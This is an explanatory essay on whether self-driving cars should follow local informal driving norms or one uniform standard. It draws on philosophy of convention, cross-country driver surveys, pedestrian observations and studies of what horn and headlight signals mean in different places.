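# Should robots and self-driving cars follow local informal norms or keep one standard everywhere?

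## What is a local road norm, and how does it differ from a law?

Road users follow the local traffic code, but they also follow informal norms that aren't written into law. People in a given city share a sense of how small a gap a driver may merge into, what a beep of the horn means and who waits for whom, and these norms vary from place to place. Human drivers who move learn the new norms as they drive, often by making mistakes that annoy people. The makers of a self-driving car have to decide in advance how it will treat such norms, usually for many cities at once.

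Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was sending driverless cars to 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Koopman's *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* describes the company's tests in London ahead of a commercial launch there. Waymo's *How we've built the World's Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) explains that the company builds one driving system for all these places. The British company Wayve took a single model through 90 cities on three continents in 90 days, under human supervision. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) says the company's engineers did not retrain the model or write code for particular regions.

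Suppose a company sends one such design to two cities. In the first, drivers on a busy road merge into two-second gaps, and the drivers behind slow down to let them in. In the second, drivers keep their speed, and a merging driver waits for a gap of four seconds or more. The shortest gap a driver will enter, measured in seconds, is called the critical gap. Both cities may have the same written rule, to change lanes only when it is safe, with no number attached. The company therefore has to choose whether to give the car each city's critical gap, one gap for both cities, or each city's gap but never less than a set minimum.

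The makers of other embodied agents (machines that act in physical space among people) face the same choice. They have to decide which side of the pavement a delivery robot keeps to, and how far from a person a care robot stops. Most of the research is about driving.

Nobody in this dispute proposes that a car ignore the written law of the country it is in. A robotaxi in London must keep left. But Garvanèse (2016), in *Should Driverless Cars also Be Borderless?*, reported that a car must adapt to other drivers' habits as well as obey a country's driving regulations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving*, give two reasons why the traffic code predicts real driving poorly. First, it leaves much open. In a congested lane change, it forbids a collision but does not specify how drivers should compete or cooperate for a gap. Second, people ignore parts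 of it, as when an experienced driver crosses a solid white line to get past a car waiting to turn left. The disagreement over local norms is about what a car should do where the code leaves the choice open or where people ignore it.

### Law, convention and social norm

A law is a formal rule with formal penalties. Informal norms are shared expectations that are not written into law, and some of them contradict it. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the opening chapter of her book on social norms, notes that an informal norm may go unenforced, or people may enforce it through gossip, open censure or ostracism. On the road, drivers use the horn and hand gestures instead.

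Informal norms come in different kinds, and philosophers have worked hardest on the convention. David Lewis gave the standard analysis in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out. Lewis started from coordination problems, situations in which people have several ways to fit their actions together and care more about fitting together than about which way they pick. A regularity in how a population behaves in such a recurring situation is a convention if five things hold and are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on):

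1. Everyone conforms to the regularity.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in about the same way.
4. Everyone wants all to conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Everyone would want the same of some rival regularity, incompatible with this one, if at least all but one followed that instead.

Lewis later loosened the definition to allow for exceptions. The fifth clause captures what is arbitrary about conventions. Driving on the right satisfies it because driving on the left would have worked as well. The habit sustains itself because anyone who departs from it alone risks a crash. Most places where people drive on the right also require it by law, so the same habit can be both a convention and a law.

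Bicchieri's social norm applies to a different kind of problem, one where people's interests conflict but they could all gain from restraint. By her definition, a rule such as "let one car in ahead of you" is a social norm in a population if enough people know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (empirical expectations) and that enough others expect them to follow it, perhaps with a penalty for refusing (normative expectations). A driver who lets cars in on these conditions, and not simply out of kindness, will close the gap if she loses either belief.

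Two features of this account matter for a machine that travels. Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population, so the same rule can be a norm in one city but not in the next. A social norm can also exist even when people don't follow it, if they have stopped believing that others do, whereas a convention ceases to exist when nobody follows it.

Philosophers disagree about how sharply conventions differ from norms. Margaret Gilbert and Andrei Marmor object that Lewis's account of conventions leaves out the "ought", the belief that people should keep to them. Lewis's answer was that conventions tend to become norms, because each person can see that others expect and want conformity. Gilbert replies that a tendency is not part of a definition. Bicchieri's observation seems more useful for traffic. Breaking a pure convention hurts only the person who breaks it, but breaking a traffic rule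 can injure someone else, so people blame the reckless driver as well as avoiding him, and the convention becomes a social norm. For any local habit, then, it helps to ask who is harmed when a car departs from it and who is harmed when a car follows it.

### What people do and what they approve of

The word "norm" also has two meanings. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated the descriptive norm, which is what most people do, from the injunctive norm, which is what people approve or disapprove of. The two are easy to confuse because people usually do what they approve of, but they can differ. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers left a large handbill under the windscreen wipers of 139 drivers returning to a hospital car park. When the floor was already covered in litter, 41% threw the handbill down, compared with 11% when the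 floor was clean. Disapproval of littering was strong and widespread throughout, but what others had visibly done still had a large effect on behaviour.

Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly, for a pattern that people follow *because* they expect others to follow it. The broader sense is more useful for traffic, since a roadside camera can count the drivers who exceed the limit without any information about their reasons. The camera cannot record whether people approve of speeding. Observation alone also cannot identify an informal prohibition. If nobody in a city sounds the horn at night, the silence may reflect a strong local taboo or just empty streets.

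### Four habits, sorted

*Merging into small gaps* is partly a coordination problem, because the two drivers need to agree on who goes first and the law seldom settles it. Illustrative payoffs show where it differs from Lewis's model. The merging driver's payoff comes first in each cell, and −10 stands for a crash or an emergency stop.

| | Lane driver eases off | Lane driver keeps speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
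| Merging driver pushes in | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |
| Merging driver waits | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |

There are two stable outcomes: one driver pushes in and the other eases off, or one waits and the other keeps speed. In either case, neither driver gains by acting differently alone. Local habit is useful because it selects between these outcomes for a gap of a given size. But the lane driver who eases off would have preferred the other to wait (1 instead of 0), so Lewis's fourth clause fails. Game theorists call this structure Hawk-Dove, or Chicken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Robert Sugden argues that stable habits in such games should also count as conventions. A habit of pushing into two-second gaps coordinates traffic, but it also leaves the braking and some of the risk to whoever is already in the lane. Misjudging the habit can be dangerous. Garvanèse attributes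 a Google car's collision with a city bus in February 2016 to an implicit rule that buses need not stop to let cars in.

*Using the horn.* Horn use is closer to a pure convention. Bicchieri's example of one is the hand signals of stock-exchange traders. Nobody condemns a trader who signals wrongly, but she fails to get her shares. Similarly, a short beep can mean "thank you", "I am beside you" or "what are you doing?", and any of these would work if everyone nearby read it the same way. Headlight flashes can also be misread, with more serious consequences. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) points out that a flash may mean "you go first" in one driving culture (the informal pattern of driving shared by the drivers of a place) and "I'm going first" in another. But bystanders have to listen to the horn, and where the road code reserves it for warnings, a friendly beep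 is also an offence.

Speeding and rolling through stop signs break the law outright. Claims Journal's *Teaching Self-Driving Cars Quirky Rules of the Road a Challenge* (2017) describes American drivers who routinely exceed the limit by 10 to 15 mph, and the "California Stop", in which a driver rolls past a stop sign when no traffic is crossing. Both are clearly descriptive norms, but whether they are also injunctive norms depends on whom one asks. When the car-parts supplier Delphi sent a prototype from San Francisco to New York at or below every speed limit, other drivers made indecent gestures at its staff, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why Automated Cars Need New Traffic Laws*. Those drivers evidently disapproved of obeying the limit, but people living beside the road had no way to give their view. Speeding does help coordinate traffic a little, since a car that matches the speed of the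 traffic around it forces fewer people to overtake. It is harder to see what a rolling stop coordinates when nobody else is there, and if the driver has missed a pedestrian, the pedestrian bears the consequences.

When a driver yields to a pedestrian, the driver loses a few seconds and the pedestrian crosses safely. Because their interests conflict, yielding is a social norm in Bicchieri's sense where drivers reliably do it, and the law often requires it too. Where drivers don't reliably yield, the descriptive norm contradicts the written rule, and pedestrians have adapted by waiting or by stepping out to make drivers stop. A self-driving car that copies the drivers in such a city puts drivers' interests ahead of pedestrians'.

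Some customs fit several of these descriptions. In the "Pittsburgh Left", which Claims Journal also describes, a driver whose light has just turned green lets one oncoming car turn left first. The custom coordinates the two drivers, but it departs from the ordinary rule that the turning car gives way. A pedestrian who starts across the side street on the same green light may not expect a car to turn in front of her.

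### Three policies and three tests

Under a **uniform policy**, the car obeys each place's written law and otherwise behaves the same way everywhere. In the merging example, it might wait for a four-second gap in both cities. Under an **adaptive policy**, the car matches each place's informal norms, so it enters two-second gaps in one city and four-second gaps in the other. Under **bounded adaptation**, the car matches local norms only within limits that are the same everywhere. It might follow the local critical gap but never enter a gap shorter than three seconds. The makers could also limit the danger directly, for instance by setting a minimum time to collision (the seconds until two road users would collide if neither changed speed or course).

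A self-driving car needs local knowledge even under a uniform policy. Wang and colleagues treat the car as both a receiver of social cues, which must predict what other drivers are about to do, and a sender, whose movements others must interpret. Any competent car has to predict other drivers' behavior well in every city where it operates. The three policies differ over what the car's own movements should signal to others.

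Companies' public statements do not always make clear which policy they follow. Waymo wrote in 2021 that its system adapts to "the local driving character", for example by climbing San Francisco's steep streets slightly slower, as residents do. Adapting is easiest in cases like this, where the local habit is at least as cautious as the alternative, but the example leaves open what the car should do when locals are *less* cautious. Some specialists favor adapting within limits. In the interviews for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), several experts wanted cars to adapt to local norms, and one named customary yielding practices. Another held that cars should keep to the legal standard even where human drivers routinely ignore it, as at roundabouts. Wang and colleagues are interested in social norms but also state that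 they are not arguing for cars that violate traffic regulations.

Three tests apply to each policy. Predictability is whether the people around the car can tell what it will do next. Adaptation clearly helps here, since a car that stops at a sign for a full three seconds, in Wang and colleagues' example, leaves other drivers wondering why it does not move. Safety is how often people get hurt, how badly, and which people. A habit can be predictable but unsafe, as speeding in dense traffic may be. Legitimacy is whether those affected by a rule have good reason to accept both the rule and how it was chosen. Bicchieri remarks that a person can find others' expectations reasonable without finding them legitimate, and a pedestrian in a city where drivers never stop might see their expectations that way. Legitimacy also applies to bounded adaptation, because somebody has to pick the three-second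 floor, and drivers in the two-second city can fairly ask why an engineer somewhere else picked it for them.

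## How much do road norms differ between places?

The two-second and four-second cities are hypothetical, and real cities are harder to compare because researchers have mostly asked drivers how they behave and far less often observed them. Death rates differ widely between countries. *Cross-cultural differences in driving behaviours* (Özkan, Lajunen and colleagues, 2006) gives 2001 figures of 7.5 road deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres in Britain, 26.7 in Greece and 73 in Turkey. But deaths also depend on cars, roads and ambulances, so these rates are little evidence of how people merge or give way.

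### What drivers say about themselves

Researchers usually compare driving habits with the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ), which the psychologist James Reason and colleagues introduced in 1990. The original version lists 50 faults, and drivers mark how often they commit each one, from 0 (never) to 5 (nearly all the time). The DBQ distinguishes errors, where a driver meant to do something safe and failed, from violations, where a driver knowingly departed from a rule or from safe practice. Misjudging the speed of an oncoming car is an error, and speeding is a violation. Later researchers split violations into ordinary ones, such as speeding, and aggressive ones, such as chasing another driver. The DBQ also covers lapses, such as forgetting where one parked, which have little to do with safety. Violations matter most for studying informal norms because drivers commit them deliberately.

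Özkan and colleagues compared 242 drivers from each of six countries, matched for age and sex, on 19 of the items. The table gives average answers to six of those items, adjusted for age, sex and mileage. The last column shows roughly what share of the variation in drivers' answers is associated with their country.

| | Finland | Britain | Netherlands | Greece | Turkey | Iran | Share due to country |
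| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed on a motorway | 2.16 | 2.41 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 10% |
| Speed on a residential road | 2.51 | 1.69 | 1.88 | 1.18 | 1.44 | 2.12 | 9% |
| Follow the car in front closely | 1.40 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 1.21 | 6% |
| Force one's way out of a junction | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 6% |
| Push in at the last minute | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 5% |
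| Sound the horn in annoyance | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.07 | 2.39 | 1.89 | 1.75 | 12% |

These answers do not match the countries' safety records. Drivers in the three safer countries (Finland, Britain and the Netherlands) reported more motorway speeding than drivers in the other three. On pushing in at the last minute, Iran differed from the other five countries, which did not differ significantly from one another. British drivers scored highest on the item closest to forcing a merge, which was pulling out so far that a driver with right of way has to stop and let them out.

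The British and the Finns may actually speed more, but Özkan and colleagues suggest that drivers in countries with strong enforcement may instead be more aware of their own offences. On many Turkish roads, traffic moves much faster than the limit, so a driver who keeps up with it may not think of herself as speeding. If that is right, people stop noticing a rule that everyone around them breaks, and the questionnaire understates speeding where it is most common.

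The same question can also mean different things in different countries. A driver in Scandinavia who sounds the horn is usually annoyed, but one in southern Europe or Iran may be saying thank you. To check for this problem, the researchers compared how answers clustered in each country with how they clustered in Britain, using an index on which 1 means an identical pattern and anything below about 0.85 or 0.90 means a real mismatch. Answers about ordinary violations scored between 0.91 and 0.94. Answers about aggressive violations scored 0.59 in Greece and no higher than 0.87 anywhere, so national scores for aggression are not strictly comparable.

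The samples also differed in ways other than nationality. The Greek drivers all came from Crete and reported about eight times the annual mileage of the British drivers, and the research assistants in Iran recruited some participants through their own friends and contacts. Statistical adjustment can only partly correct for these differences.

Warner and colleagues (2011) also compared Finland, Sweden, Greece and Turkey. *A Cross "Ethnical" Comparison of the Driver Behaviour Questionnaire (DBQ)* (Bener, Verjee and colleagues, 2013) reports that the items that best identified errors and lapses in that study differed among Finland, Sweden and Turkey, but staying in a closing lane until the last moment was grouped with the violations in all three. An earlier survey by Warner's group fits badly with the six-country results. According to *Can infrastructure improvements mitigate unsafe traffic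 safety culture* (Jamson, Uzondu and Hibberd, 2020), it found that Swedish drivers reported keeping to the speed limit *more* of the time than Turkish drivers did. The two surveys worded the question differently, which may be enough to reverse the order of a safe and a dangerous country.

In all these comparisons, the roads differ as well as the drivers. Bener and colleagues instead compared four groups who all drive in Qatar. Nurses at health centres interviewed 471 Qataris, 445 Jordanians, 461 people from the Indian subcontinent and 447 Filipinos. For crossing a junction after the lights had turned red, the average score was 1.49 among Qataris, 1.31 among drivers from the Indian subcontinent, 1.12 among Jordanians and 0.54 among Filipinos. Qataris also scored highest on overtaking slow drivers on the inside (2.29, against 1.45 for Filipinos) and on every other violation listed.

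These drivers share a traffic code, a police force and a road network, so none of those can fully explain the gaps. The gaps may reflect habits brought from home, but they could also reflect education or occupation, because 60% of the Filipinos had a university degree, compared with 17% of the Qataris, and the analysis adjusted for age, sex and mileage but not for education or occupation. A migrant may also have more to lose than a citizen by breaking the law, or by admitting it to an interviewer. The groups did not clearly differ in how many had ever had an accident (52% of Qataris and 45% of Filipinos, a gap that could be due to chance).

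### The 39-country survey

The largest current source is ESRA, the E-Survey of Road Users' Attitudes, which the Belgian road-safety institute Vias coordinates. *Measuring road safety performance and culture* (Pires, Meesmann and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition, from 2023, which had 37,093 respondents in 39 countries. The Technical University of Denmark lists the fourth edition, now under way, as running until the end of 2028.

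In the ESRA survey, car drivers were asked whether they had exceeded the speed limit in a built-up area at least once in the past 30 days. The share who said they had was 76% in Finland, 65% in Portugal, 48% in Germany, 37% in Italy, 35% in the United States and 22% in Türkiye. Finnish drivers also reported the most residential speeding in the 2006 study, and Turkish drivers were again near the bottom. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a pattern that appears in two different questionnaires 17 years apart, but a lasting national difference in how people answer would produce the same pattern.

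The table's figure of 5.5% for the United Kingdom is probably a misprint. It is far below every other country's figure. NRSO's *Self-reported Speeding per road user type, Europe 2023*, a summary of the same survey by a road-safety observatory in Athens, also ranks British drivers lowest in Europe, but at 40%. That summary may use a different speeding question, so its 40% can't simply replace the 5.5%.

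Unlike the DBQ, ESRA also measures what people find acceptable. Only 8.5% of Finns called it acceptable to speed in a built-up area, compared with a European average of 4.7%. If those answers are sincere, speeding in Finnish towns is a descriptive norm (something people commonly do) but not an injunctive one (something people approve of). A car that learned only from traffic would copy a habit that very few Finns call acceptable.

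People in different countries also disagree about which driving faults are most serious. Farooq, Moslem and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Importance of Driver Behavior Criteria Related to Road Safety*, asked experienced drivers in four countries to compare faults in pairs. Among the most specific faults, drivers in Pakistan and China ranked failing to yield to pedestrians first, while those in Hungary and Turkey ranked drink-driving first. Agreement between the countries' rankings was 0.24 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

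People also flatter themselves in self-reports. In a five-country survey by Ersan, Uzumcuoglu and colleagues (2020), *Cross-cultural differences in driver aggression, aberrant, and positive driver behaviors*, drivers in every country except Russia rated other drivers as more aggressive than themselves. Bener and colleagues defend the method by citing research in which drivers' reported violations correlated with measurements of their motorway driving. Such a correlation shows that the questionnaire can rank drivers who share roads and a sense of what counts as an offence, but not that it can rank countries. Sweden is one of the two safest countries in European Road Safety Charter's *Europe is moving at two speeds on road safety* (2026), with 19 road deaths per million inhabitants against an EU average of 43. Yet Swedes in the ESRA survey were slightly more likely than the European average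 to report speeding in urban areas (49% against 47%) and much more likely to report crossing on red on foot (59% against 45%).

### Watching people cross on red

Observation avoids some of these problems, and the best-known comparison is of pedestrians. *Cultural influence of social information use in pedestrian road-crossing behaviours* (Pelé, Sueur and colleagues, 2017) reports observations from three sites in Strasbourg and four in Nagoya, Japan. In Strasbourg 41.9% of crossings were against the red light, compared with 2.1% in Nagoya. *French pedestrians see green light when it's red*, an AFP report in Gulf Times, gives the sample as 3,814 crossings in Strasbourg and 1,631 in Nagoya.

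The same team had earlier studied pedestrians with nobody else nearby and found that 67% crossed on red in France and 6.9% in Japan. With others present, the rates were 37% lower in France and 70% lower in Japan, so Pelé and colleagues infer that the presence of others makes people in both countries less likely to cross on red. This is plausible but not certain, because the earlier Japanese observations came from Inuyama, a much smaller place than Nagoya, and differences between the sites may explain part of the drop.

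Measured this way, the difference between the countries is very large, but it mostly doesn't show up in the ESRA survey, where 51% of French pedestrians and 37% of Japanese pedestrians said they had crossed on red in the past 30 days. Both results can be true because the survey counts someone who crossed on red once the same as someone who does it on every trip to work. The relevant figure for a self-driving car is the share of crossings made on red, because it encounters crossings one at a time.

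Nationality also mattered more here than gender. Men broke the rule in 40.6% of cases and women in 25.7%, a gap of about 15 percentage points, compared with 40 points between the two cities.

A simple count of people who cross on red leaves out a detail that a self-driving car would need. Pelé and Deneubourg modelled when the first person steps off the kerb in France and Japan, and found three distinct processes: one during the red, one just before the pedestrian light turns green and one after it has turned. Someone who steps out a second before the green technically crosses on red, but she is responding to the signals rather than to gaps in the traffic, so a driver who still has an amber light should expect her.

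The evidence on merging is less clean. The closest equivalent is the recordings of motorway traffic that researchers have made in Germany, China and the United States, but the roads differ as well as the drivers.

### Culture, police, road design or traffic?

Driving habits can differ between places because of weak enforcement, road layout or the amount of traffic, as well as driving culture. Few studies vary one of these factors while holding the others constant, so a difference that remains after a comparison isn't necessarily cultural.

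*Culture Influences Pedestrian Behavior at Crosswalks, Study Says* (Miller, 2013) reports that the French and Japanese sites, in Strasbourg and Inuyama, were nearly identical in street width, traffic volume and speed limit. Street width and traffic volume therefore don't explain why the French pedestrians crossed on red about ten times as often as the Japanese. Cédric Sueur, who led the later study, told AFP that fear of a fine was no greater in Japan than in France, and attributed the gap to a weaker French concern for social approval. The observations are stronger evidence against street width and traffic as causes than for Sueur's explanation, because concern for approval can't be filmed.

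*Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), by the economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel, uses the parking habits of United Nations diplomats in New York as a natural experiment in enforcement. Until 2002, diplomatic immunity let diplomats ignore parking tickets without penalty. They all used the same streets under the same rules, so differences between them had to have another cause. Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption ran up significantly more unpaid tickets. In 2002 the authorities gained the power to confiscate offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid violations fell by almost 98%.

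This result supports both sides of the argument. The diplomats brought habits or attitudes from home, which showed clearly while nothing restrained them. A credible penalty then removed nearly all of the behaviour without first requiring a change in culture. Parking is an imperfect stand-in for merging, though, because parking at a fire hydrant involves no coordination with other drivers. A driver who stops forcing her way into traffic, in a city where others still do, may be unable to merge. Enforcement would probably work more slowly on habits that depend on what other drivers do.

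Jamson and colleagues used a driving simulator in Leeds to compare the effects of culture and road infrastructure on driving. Of the 48 participants, 16 had driven only in Nigeria, 16 only in the UK and 16 in both. Everyone drove the same 20 km route twice, once with few signs, markings and signals and once with the full British set. If drivers behave badly because the road gives them poor information, they should have driven more safely with the full set.

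Adding speed signs and road markings did not make people who had driven only in Nigeria drive like those who had driven only in the UK. On a stretch with a 30 mph limit, the Nigeria-only drivers averaged 44.5 mph without speed signs and 43.6 mph with them. The UK-only drivers went from 35.5 to 32.8 mph, and across the whole experiment the extra infrastructure had no statistically significant effect on speed. Where solid white lines forbade overtaking, 11 of the 16 Nigeria-only drivers overtook anyway, compared with 8 when the lines were missing. Only one UK-only driver overtook in either condition. When a car pulled out of a side road, the Nigeria-only drivers came within about 1.4 seconds of a collision, against more than 2 seconds for those who had driven in both countries. The UK-only drivers, at 1.6 to 1.7 seconds, were not reliably better than the Nigeria-only drivers. The three groups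 did not differ in how often they ran a light that had just changed to amber.

Jamson and colleagues conclude that traffic safety culture explains the drivers' behaviour better than the road environment does. However, the groups were small and differed in training as well as culture. The researchers note that drivers with UK experience would have passed a hazard perception test to get their licences, and some of the Nigeria-only drivers may not have known what the double white lines meant. The most serious limit is that the researchers added only signs and paint, which drivers can ignore, and nothing that physically slows them, such as a roundabout or speed hump. The experiment is therefore evidence against expecting signs to change habits, but it doesn't show how much a rebuilt junction would change them.

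Drivers with experience of both Britain and Nigeria drove much like the British, at 34.7 mph without speed signs and 32.5 mph with them. If people kept their old driving habits when they moved, this group should have fallen somewhere near the middle, between the British and Nigerian drivers. People who move seem to learn the habits of the new place, or at least to use them on a British-looking road. However, people who emigrate may have been more careful to begin with, and nobody tested whether the same drivers go back to Nigerian habits in Lagos.

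The evidence that road design influences behavior is better within single countries. Pellecuer, an engineer at the University of the West of England, argues that junction designers focus on how well signals serve motor vehicles and rarely consider pedestrians, who then cross on red. On that account, pedestrians cross on red partly because the wait is long. *Eye image effect in the context of pedestrian safety* cites research in which pedestrians broke the rules less often as the number of traffic lanes increased. *I Don't Care About Social Control* reports that among 2,967 pedestrians observed in Strasbourg, crossing on red varied with the location as well as with age, sex and the presence of other people. The 41.9% figure for Strasbourg is an average over the crossings studied and would have been different at others.

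Traffic density has had the least attention in these comparisons, although it could produce different merging habits without any help from culture. Suppose cars pass at random at an average rate of *q* per second, and a driver waits for a gap of at least *t* seconds. Her average wait is

(e^(*qt*) − *qt* − 1) / *q* seconds.

If cars arrive at random, a driver who insists on a four-second gap waits 1.7 seconds on average on a road carrying 600 cars an hour. At 1,800 cars an hour, she waits 8.8 seconds and a queue forms behind her, but accepting two-second gaps would cut her wait to 1.4 seconds. Real traffic isn't random, so the exact numbers don't matter much. But drivers in the two invented cities could be equally patient and differ only in how much traffic they face. If so, drivers in the two-second city would go back to longer gaps at six in the morning, when traffic is light, and a car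 that had learned "the local gap" from rush-hour data would push into short gaps for no reason.

### From a country to a junction

Drivers within a country differ a great deal. In the six-country questionnaire, country accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers about pushing in at the last minute, so knowing a driver's nationality reduces the typical error in guessing their answer by less than 3% (1 − √0.95). Even for using the horn, where countries differed most, the reduction is about 6%. The real influence of country is somewhat larger, because part of the remaining variation is noise in the questionnaire, but a car that used the national average to predict each driver's behavior would still be wrong about most drivers.

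Occupation can matter as much as nationality. *Driving anger dimensions and their relationship with aberrant driver behavior in Lebanon* (Youssef, Salameh and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,102 drivers in Lebanon. Professional drivers scored 0.43 points per question higher on ordinary violations than people in other jobs. The widest gap between any two of the six countries in the 2006 study was 0.33 points, on a scale with the same number of steps. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the questionnaire differ. Still, as the share of taxis on a Beirut street changes during the day, driving there may vary as much as it does between two countries.

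Some road habits vary sharply between countries. A car tuned to how pedestrians in Strasbourg behave at red lights would, if moved to Nagoya unchanged, brake for pedestrians who were not going to step out. But the evidence doesn't support giving cars a single assertiveness setting for each country, on a scale from "Finnish" to "Iranian", because the order of the countries changes from one habit to the next. The Greek drivers, for example, sounded their horns the most but had the lowest score for ordinary violations.

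It would make more sense to measure each habit at the junction and time of day where the car will meet it, and to use the national pattern as a first guess that local data should soon replace. The designer also needs some idea of why the habit exists, because the reason determines how long the data will stay accurate. If pedestrians cross on red because the signal keeps them waiting for two minutes, the city can end the habit by retiming the light. A new enforcement power ended nearly all of the New York diplomats' violations. Drivers who force their way in at the end of a short slip road may stop once engineers lengthen it.

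A car with outdated data about such places can be too cautious or, much worse, too aggressive. It might slow down for pedestrians it wrongly expects to step out, which delays its passengers by a few seconds. But if it keeps entering two-second gaps after other drivers have stopped expecting anyone to, it pulls out in front of people who are no longer ready to brake.

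## Should a machine use the horn and headlights as locals do?

Drivers signal to one another with their horns and lights, and the meaning of a beep or a flash varies by place. A self-driving car in a new city has to work out what other drivers mean by these signals. Whether it should also send them is a separate decision, and sending them is harder to defend than interpreting them.

### What a honk means, and how anyone knows

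*Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-Cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the widest comparison, and it sorts honks by function. Traffic-related honks warn of danger, help with a lane change or alert a driver who hasn't noticed the green light. Emotion-related honks complain about someone's driving, and social honks greet or thank. Drivers in most places honk for all of these reasons, but how often they honk and which function stands out vary by country.

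| | How often drivers honk | Prominent functions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada, United States | Uncommon, except in big cities such as New York | Traffic |
| Germany, Switzerland, Netherlands, Nordic countries | Very uncommon; legal only as a warning | Traffic |
| Italy, Greece | Very common | Traffic, social |
| Egypt | Common | Traffic, social |
| China | Common | Traffic, emotion |
| India, Thailand, Vietnam | Very common | Traffic, emotion, social |

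The meaning of light signals also varies by country. According to the review, drivers in Hungary use a double flash to thank a driver who has yielded, and in Japan it often means thanks or sorry. In Italy and China it is a warning. Drivers in Arab countries may flash their hazard lights to thank someone or to invite another driver to pass.

These lists are a weak basis for programming a car. Dong and colleagues drew on blogs and expert opinion as well as research, and they acknowledge that scientific comparisons of lights and gestures are very rare. Their sources for the horn table include a travel article and several personal blogs, and they cite nothing for Germany or the Nordic countries. They never define a "double flash", and their British entry (a car that has a problem or must stop urgently) sounds like hazard lights, not headlights. In the preprint (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2024),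 a double flash in Germany meant that the driver intended to overtake or merge, but in the published version it is mainly for warnings and emergencies.

Surveys within single countries are more informative, and they show that drivers in the same country also disagree about what signals mean. Carsales' *New study shows Aussies don't speak the same road language* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 Australian drivers, which a tyre maker commissioned. Two-thirds took a headlight flash as a warning of police or speed cameras, and 9% took it to mean "after you". *Driver-to-Driver Communication Skills* (2024) tested 400 road users in Durban, South Africa, with animations of 16 traffic signals, half of them informal. It counted the most popular answer as correct, which is reasonable for a convention. Answers differed significantly with experience on eight of the 16 signals, though only about 19 of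 the respondents were novice drivers.

*Horn Use Patterns and Acoustic Characteristics in Congested Urban Traffic* (2025) examines one city much more closely. The researchers recorded rush-hour traffic on a main road in Ho Chi Minh City, where most people travel by motorcycle, and interviewed 10 motorcycle-taxi drivers and 20 students who ride every day. They identified six horn patterns:

- One short press, of about half a second, asks the vehicle ahead to speed up or makes its driver aware of the rider behind. Riders also use it to greet a friend.
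- Two short presses repeat the request or give a second warning, and three usually follow when two haven't worked.
- One long press, typically at higher speed, tells a slow vehicle ahead that the matter is urgent.
- One or two short presses and then a long one urge nearby drivers to take extra care, and may also express irritation.

This is detailed enough to be useful to an engineer. But the researchers asked riders about horn use in general and did not test whether other riders understand each pattern as intended.

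How people react to a horn also depends on the situation. In *The Effect of Communicational Signals on Drivers' Emotion States*, Ba, Zhang and Salvendy put 20 young Chinese men in a driving simulator and compared their reactions to the same manoeuvres with and without a signal. Participants felt better when a driver behind sounded the horn after they had made way than when he passed in silence, but they felt worse when he sounded it to demand that they move. To understand a horn, a car therefore needs to recognise who has just yielded to whom as well as the sound itself.

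### One flash, two readings

Suppose a self-driving taxi is waiting to turn across the oncoming lane. It has learned that a flash of the headlights means "go ahead" from a city where that is usually true. An approaching driver flashes hers to mean "I am coming through". She might typically be 45 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h.

1. At 0 seconds, she flashes. If nobody brakes, she will reach the taxi's path in 3.2 seconds.
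2. At 0.5 seconds, the taxi pulls out. It has to travel 12 metres to clear her lane, and at a normal acceleration of 2 metres per second squared this takes 3.5 seconds. It will be clear at 4.0 seconds, which is too late.
3. At 1.0 seconds, she notices the taxi moving. She has just told it to stay where it is, so she isn't expecting this, and she needs another 1.5 seconds to get her foot on the brake.
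4. At 2.5 seconds, she brakes hard. She has about 10 metres left and needs about 14 to stop.
5. At 3.5 seconds, she hits the taxi at roughly 25 km/h.

She and the taxi each followed a convention correctly, but they followed different ones. If the taxi had waited, it would have lost only a few seconds. The delay would have been about as short even if she had meant "go ahead", because she would have begun to slow down and the taxi could have measured that. Gentle braking would have slowed her from 50 to about 43 km/h within a second.

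Better local data does not make it safe to rely on a headlight flash alone. If 95 drivers in 100 flash to give way, a self-driving taxi that moves on every flash will still pull out in front of the other five. The taxi should treat a flash as a reason to check for braking, and wait until the other car is actually slowing down to let it through.

Agreement between the two drivers isn't always enough to make a flash safe either. Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* describes a near miss in which one driver flashes, another pulls out of a side road, and a third has to brake hard. The examiners ask whether either of the first two could see the third car coming past the parked cars. Britain's Highway Code, in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, tells drivers to flash only to let others know they are there, and never to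 assume that a flash is an invitation to proceed.

### Reading a signal and sending one

Even a car with a uniform policy has good reason to understand local signals. *DeepSignals* (2019), an early attempt to teach machines to read turn signals and emergency flashers, points out that these lights can give several seconds of warning, whereas a driver's movements are subtle and reveal her intentions only shortly beforehand. Misunderstanding a signal does little harm if the car is built to handle the ambiguity. The taxi can allow for both meanings of the flash and act only when the turn is safe under either.

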